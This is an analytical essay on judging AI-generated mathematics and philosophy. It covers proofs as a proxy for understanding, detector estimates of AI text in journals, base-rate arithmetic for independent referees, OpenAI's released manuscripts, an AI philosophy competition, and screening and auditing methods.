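Developers can protect a test by keeping it out of training. For example, they might train a system with debate and have readers who took no part in the training judge the results. But if they build twenty systems and release the one those readers like best, they are still selecting for errors the readers miss, just as they would be if they picked the best of a thousand essays.

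### Proofs as a proxy for understanding

Computer proof-checking is the hardest of these tests to cheat, because in practice only a valid proof passes. But in 2026, when AI systems began to solve famous open problems, many mathematicians objected that valid proofs were not what they had really wanted. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and others, 2026).

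The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies racing to announce solutions leave no time for this, and that ideas conceived by AI will never become fully alive unless mathematicians develop them. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, notes that Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had been publicly optimistic about AI for years.

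This is a causal Goodhart effect. Human mathematicians usually had to understand something new to solve an old problem, so a proof was good evidence of understanding. An AI system can produce a correct proof without any person gaining that understanding, even when nobody cheats. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds that understanding also has practical value, because people who lack it can't work out what they need to know.

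Whether the proxy has failed depends on the goal. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. For the second group, a proof is more than a proxy for understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, and he sees machine-made proofs as more tools of the same kind.

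Proofs had also become a target before AI systems could write them. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response, points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their publication lists. Bessis jokes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematicians earned no points for definitions and lost points for explaining other people's work.

Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes another proxy. He wants mathematicians to give academic credit for "motivated explanations", which answer the question "how would you think of that?" A proof can begin with a definition, but a motivated explanation first establishes the problem that the definition addresses. It may start with a natural idea that is wrong and then correct it. A reader checks such an explanation by asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from. Sanderson accepts that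 no computer will ever check this the way Lean checks proofs.

Philosophers who think their subject aims at understanding could use the same standard. An essay might begin with the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, show why it is attractive, and lead the reader to a case where it fails. But Sanderson's guideline is that the audience should feel they could have made the discovery themselves, and a developer could train a system to produce that feeling without the understanding.

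## Sorting AI philosophy in large volumes

AI systems can write philosophy much faster than people can read it, so readers also have to decide which essays to test. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, tried to measure how much AI writing has reached print. He collected papers from 2021 onwards: 196 from *Philosophers' Imprint* and 372 from *Ergo*, two respected journals, and 4,723 from PhilSci-Archive and 29,954 from PhilPapers, two online archives. His main result covers 11,954 published papers.

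Noichl used MELD, an open-source program that scores how closely a text resembles AI writing. For each collection he set the threshold so that MELD wrongly flagged 1% of the material from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predates ChatGPT. By 2026 about 12% of the text scored above the threshold. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) presents this figure as the share of published philosophy that involves some AI assistance, and adds that the figure depends on the detector and the threshold.

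In its developers' tests, MELD caught 99.7% of AI texts at this threshold. If it did as well on philosophy, correcting for false alarms would lower the estimate to about 11%. But Noichl suspects it is weaker on text from the newest models. If it caught only half of the AI text, the true share would be about 22%. The estimate also includes human work that a model only translated or polished, so it doesn't measure how many of the arguments came from AI systems.

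The figures are very different in other fields. A working paper described in Weinberg's *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (2026) found AI writing in 29% of American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026. According to Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used* (2026), only 9 of 273 articles in top law reviews (3.3%) showed any sign of it in 2025, though that study used a stricter detector, Pangram. Authors' own statements are not a reliable alternative to detectors, since some philosophers do not disclose their AI use, as Amos Wollen argues in a post listed in Weinberg's *Mini-Heap* (2026).

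Journals have to handle many papers they never publish, and Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. Even one such paper can waste an expert's time. A referee told Daily Nous that after about 20 minutes he was convinced a submission was mostly AI-written, but the editor was less sure, so the referee still had to write comments on it.

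Some referees use AI too. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* quotes a graduate student who waited months for a report and got one written by AI, which she could have requested from a model herself. The publisher Elsevier tells reviewers not to use generative AI to assess papers.

In August 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by AI. *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026) reports that the article's author, Simon Goldstein, said using AI well leads to the discovery of more new and important truths, and that the editor hoped the article would start a debate about policy. Later that month the journal strictly limited AI use. One of its associate editors explained that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers. An AI-written paper could serve the first purpose as well as any other paper,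 but it is poor evidence of its author's talent. Editors of several leading journals will discuss a common response at a conference in New York in April 2027.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 papers, of which 100 are real advances. The base rate, or share of advances before any screening, is 1%. A referee accepts 80% of the advances and 5% of the other papers, which comes to 80 advances and 495 others. She judges nearly 95% of all the papers correctly, but only 14% of the papers she accepts are advances.

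A second referee can help a great deal if her mistakes are independent of the first one's. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that a paper is an advance by 16 (0.80/0.05). The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 16 to 99 after one acceptance, and reach 256 to 99 after two, which is a probability of 72%.

| Who has to accept the paper | Advances accepted | Others accepted | Share that are advances |
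|---|---|---|---|
| One referee | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Two independent referees | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Two referees, the second repeating the first's verdict on half the papers | 72 | 260 | 22% |
| Two referees who make all the same mistakes | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Three independent referees | 51 | 1 | 98% |

The second referee also adds little work, because she reads only the 575 papers the first accepted. But if both referees give a paper to the same language model and send back its report, the result is close to the fourth row of the table, and the editor may not know they did this.

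Each additional referee also rejects some advances, and three together reject about half. The history of neglected philosophy suggests that referees may be most likely to reject the most original ones.

Rejecting bad papers matters more here than recognising good ones. If the single referee accepted every advance, the share of accepted papers that are advances would rise only from 14% to 17%. If she instead cut her rate of accepting bad papers from 5% to 1%, the share would rise to 45%. Systems trained or selected for persuasiveness will push that rate up. If it reached 10%, fewer than one in thirteen accepted papers would be an advance.

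### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians also had to deal with a large volume of AI work in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg 2026) reports that they contained 337 results on open problems, and that the average result took about three hours of computing. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, published in November, about 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, had computer-checkable proof code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*.

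When a manuscript includes proof code, a computer can check the proof, and it accepts practically no invalid ones. Even at a base rate of one valid proof in a thousand attempts, nearly all the proofs that passed would be valid. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the code states the intended theorem and decide whether the theorem is interesting. They can also tolerate bad writing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the manuscripts too badly written to read without AI help, but still expected to learn a lot from them.

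Philosophers have no agreed way to check premises. They also have few problems stated precisely enough for everyone to recognise a solution, and few mistakes that everyone would accept as fatal. A mathematician who finds a sign error in her proof has to repair or withdraw it, but a philosopher can usually defend a premise that is attacked, so a bad paper may never be withdrawn.

OpenAI's mathematical advisory group called the release the beginning of human understanding of the results, and asked for all the prompts and the AI agents' recorded reasoning. Philosophers could make the same request. The prompts would show how much of an argument came from a person, and the full record would show how many drafts were discarded.

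Weinberg thinks some philosophical questions, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a principle is compatible with a judgement, are more like mathematics, and he expects AI systems to become good at answering them. Journals could then ask for code with any paper whose main claim answers such a question, but the policy wouldn't cover most papers about whether a premise is true.

### Attempts to measure philosophical skill

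Philosophers have begun to test what AI systems can do when people try to get the best work out of them. The AI Philosophy Competition, organised by Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore, closed to entries on 31 October 2026. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to generate most of each essay, though people could guide it, and entrants had to report how they produced their essays. The twelve judges announced at the launch include David Chalmers, Herman Cappelen, Hilary Greaves and Daniel Greco. The best three essays win prizes of $1,000 to $3,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

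AI agents could enter too, but each needed a human "custodian" to provide a real name and an email address. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a message from an agent called Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words and was having trouble with this rule. The rule seems sensible, because an agent can produce essays without limit, and a cap of three per entrant would do little if agents could enter under as many names as they liked.

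The competition should show how good these judges think the best AI-generated philosophy is. It will show much less about how often AI produces good philosophy, because entrants choose which essays to submit. The reports on method may help if entrants say how many essays they discarded. The judges also know that every entry is mostly AI-generated, which could raise or lower their marks. The organisers could check for this by mixing in some unlabelled essays by human philosophers.

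Another project, a study that Daily Nous reported on 25 September 2026, aims to measure AI systems' capacity for philosophical research directly.

### Strohmaier's case for AI-driven philosophy

In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research and welcomes this. His argument relies only on the kind of AI technology that leading laboratories already have.

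Strohmaier starts from the fact that philosophical questions depend on each other. Someone working on a question in metaphysics may need results from the philosophy of language, the theory of knowledge or physics, and nobody can follow all of these literatures. AI agents could search them for relevant claims, translate published theories into formal language, and look for counterexamples. There is always another counterexample to try, so philosophers should get better results the more money they spend on computing. Strohmaier concludes that philosophy will become "capital-intensive", with philosophers using expensive computing for work they used to do by thinking.

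Sceptics answer that AI philosophy is dull. When they ask a model for a paper, the result is disappointing or needs so much help that they might as well have written it themselves. Strohmaier accepts much of this. He finds AI prose painful, agrees that models tend to dwell on minor technical points, and knows of no well-documented case in which an AI system has solved a philosophical problem. But he thinks a system can test thousands of formal theories without good prose or great originality. Kaufman's objection is harder for him to answer, because someone who denies that philosophers accumulate truths has no reason to want philosophical truths produced faster.

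Even someone who wants more philosophical truths could doubt that philosophers are held back by a lack of computing. Strohmaier's examples of what AI can do are a disproof in geometry and a faster way to multiply matrices, both of which people can check exactly. Suppose a system discovers that a theory of rational choice implies that people should sometimes pay to avoid learning something useful. A computer can confirm the implication, but philosophers must still decide whether it refutes the theory, and some will accept it instead, as some accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Strohmaier recognises that formal areas such as decision theory are the most promising. In other areas, he hopes that AI systems can at least establish which positions could survive in a rational equilibrium, but there may be a great many of these.

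If a bigger computing budget produced 100,000 papers, 1,000 of them advances, still only 14% of the papers the referee accepted would be advances, and she would have ten times as much to read. His plan is therefore most convincing where the computer can also do most of the checking.

### Ways to ration expert reading

Staged screening can save experts' time by using a cheap test to remove most papers before an expert sees them. *Just Ask the Model* mentions an open-source system that writes detailed critiques for about $4 a paper, which would be $40,000 for 10,000 papers. Some publishers restrict reviewers' use of AI but allow controlled AI screening by the publisher.

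Suppose an AI screen passes 90% of the advances and 20% of the other papers, which is 2,070 papers in total. One expert reads all of these, and a second, independent expert reads the papers the first accepts.

| Method | Expert readings | Advances accepted | Share that are advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, no screen | 10,575 | 64 | 72% |
| Screen with independent errors | 2,241 | 58 | 92% |
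| Screen that passes every bad paper the first expert would accept | 2,637 | 58 | 70% |

The last row shows that a screen with the same blind spots as the first expert doesn't improve the quality of the accepted papers, but it still cuts the reading by about three-quarters. That makes it useful, as long as nobody counts it as another referee.

However, a screen's accuracy can change. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models? (2026)* describes an automated judge of stories that had agreed well with human ratings on one set of texts. On closely matched pairs of stories from newer models, it almost always preferred the version written with reasoning, while human readers had no overall preference. A screen that works on this year's philosophy papers might also fail on next year's.

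Random audits can detect this. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) provides a template. GPT-5.5 rated all 784 theories in the study, while two professors rated random samples of 160 and 80 without knowing who or what had produced each theory. The researchers could compare the model's ratings with the professors'. A journal could run the same comparison every year and include papers that its screen had rejected.

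Audits are much worse at finding rare advances or measuring how many there are. If 1% of papers are advances, a random sample of 200 should contain about two. The referee from the earlier example would accept about 11 or 12 papers, nearly all by mistake, and might conclude that almost 6% of the papers were advances. She could correct for this only if she knew her error rates very accurately.

Auditors do better with faults that are easy to confirm, such as invented references or misreported sources. If they check 30 random papers from one AI system and find no such faults, probably fewer than 10% of its papers have one, since at 10% the chance of finding none would be about 4%. If ten of the 30 are faulty, an editor has good reason to reject the rest of the system's papers unread. The risk of rejection also gives the system's operator a reason to check papers before submitting them.

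Journals could also require each paper to state what would count against it. The essay on moral disagreement might state that its first premise fails if well-informed people can disagree about a question that has an objective answer. A referee who remembered that historians disagree about Richard III could then reject the argument after reading one page. Clay and Ontiveros's Pensatura, which already records each argument's premises, could supply such statements automatically. If the requirement lowered the rate of mistaken acceptances from 5% to 2%, the share of advances among papers accepted by one referee would double to 29%. It would also make philosophical mistakes harder to dispute, more like sign errors in mathematics, because authors could not easily dismiss an objection they had already called fatal.

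An author could still name only objections she knows she can answer. An editor could make this harder by giving a second referee only the thesis and premises, asking what would count against them, and comparing the referee's list with the author's.
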